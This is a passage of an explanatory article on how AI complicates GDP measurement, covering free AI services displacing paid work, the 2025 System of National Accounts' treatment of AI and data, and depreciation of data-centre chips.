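AI that replaces people could still lead to larger errors, as Korinek and McKelvey argue. A search engine saves a researcher time, but the researcher's hours are still limited. If AI does the research itself, compute limits how much work it can do instead, and therefore how much statisticians could miss.

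GDP can also move in the wrong direction when a free service replaces paid work. If a household stops paying an accountant $2,000 and gets the same tax return from a free chatbot, measured consumption falls by $2,000. Free online encyclopaedias did this to a small industry, and AI could do it to large ones. GDP would then recover only as displaced workers found other work. However, companies have to pay for the chips that run a free service, so they seem unlikely to give away most of the economy's work. Very large errors therefore seem more likely to come from price indexes that miss improvements in paid services.

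### The 2025 accounting rules

In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP. Under the new standard, AI is treated as a kind of software, and countries are asked to report investment in it separately. This should reduce the guesswork in estimates of AI's contribution to growth.

The new rules also count data as a produced asset. Under the 2008 rules, a company that spent $1 million collecting data for its own use mostly recorded a cost, and only the database that held the data counted as investment. Under the new rules the data count too, so GDP would be up to $1 million higher. Since data rarely have a market price, statisticians will usually value them at what they cost to produce. A company that spends twice as much on data will therefore appear to have invested twice as much, even if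 its models don't improve, so the change measures more of the inputs to AI but not much of its effects.

GDP still excludes free services, though the new standard encourages countries to estimate their value in separate accounts. The standard also gives more prominence to net domestic product, which subtracts the wear and ageing of capital from GDP. This matters for AI because chips go out of date quickly. If the $60 billion of chips in the data centre lasted five years, their depreciation alone would make net domestic product about $12 billion a year lower than GDP.

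Most countries that plan to adopt the standard aim to do so in 2029 or 2030. They will normally revise earlier years at the same time, so including data should raise the level of GDP more than its growth rate.
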